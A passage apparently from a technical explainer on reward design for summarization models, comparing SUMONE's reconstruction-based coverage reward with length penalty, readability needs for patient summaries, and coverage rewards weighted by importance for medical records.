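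These outputs all have the same support rate. The harmonic mean is lower for the two that leave facts out, but it is the same for C as for a copy.

*SUMONE* (2026) rewards coverage and penalizes length. It trains a model to summarize an AI agent's long work history so that the agent can continue without rereading everything. Another model tries to reconstruct hidden blocks of the history from the summary. A judge scores how much of each block it recovered (recall) and how much of the reconstruction is correct (precision). The reward is the average of recall plus precision, minus a penalty that grows with the summary's length.

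A length penalty prevents a model from keeping the whole history, and it suits cases where the reader is another program. It could be the wrong choice for a patient, because it would rank the copied kidney note (28 words) above C (31 words), although C is three grade levels easier to read. A summarizer for lay readers therefore needs a reward for readability as well as for support and coverage.

Re-RIGHT already comes close to this combination, but it protects every sentence equally. That works for simplification, but not for a summary that has to leave out most of its source.

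A coverage reward for summaries must weight facts by their importance. A ranking like OmitEHR's could supply the weights for medical records, at least for summaries that clinicians read. CANOE's proxy reward, which uses one question per passage, could also be adapted to test coverage. A pharmacist could write ten questions per passage about what a patient must know, and the model would earn a reward for each question its summary answers. None of the experiments described here trained a summarizer this way.
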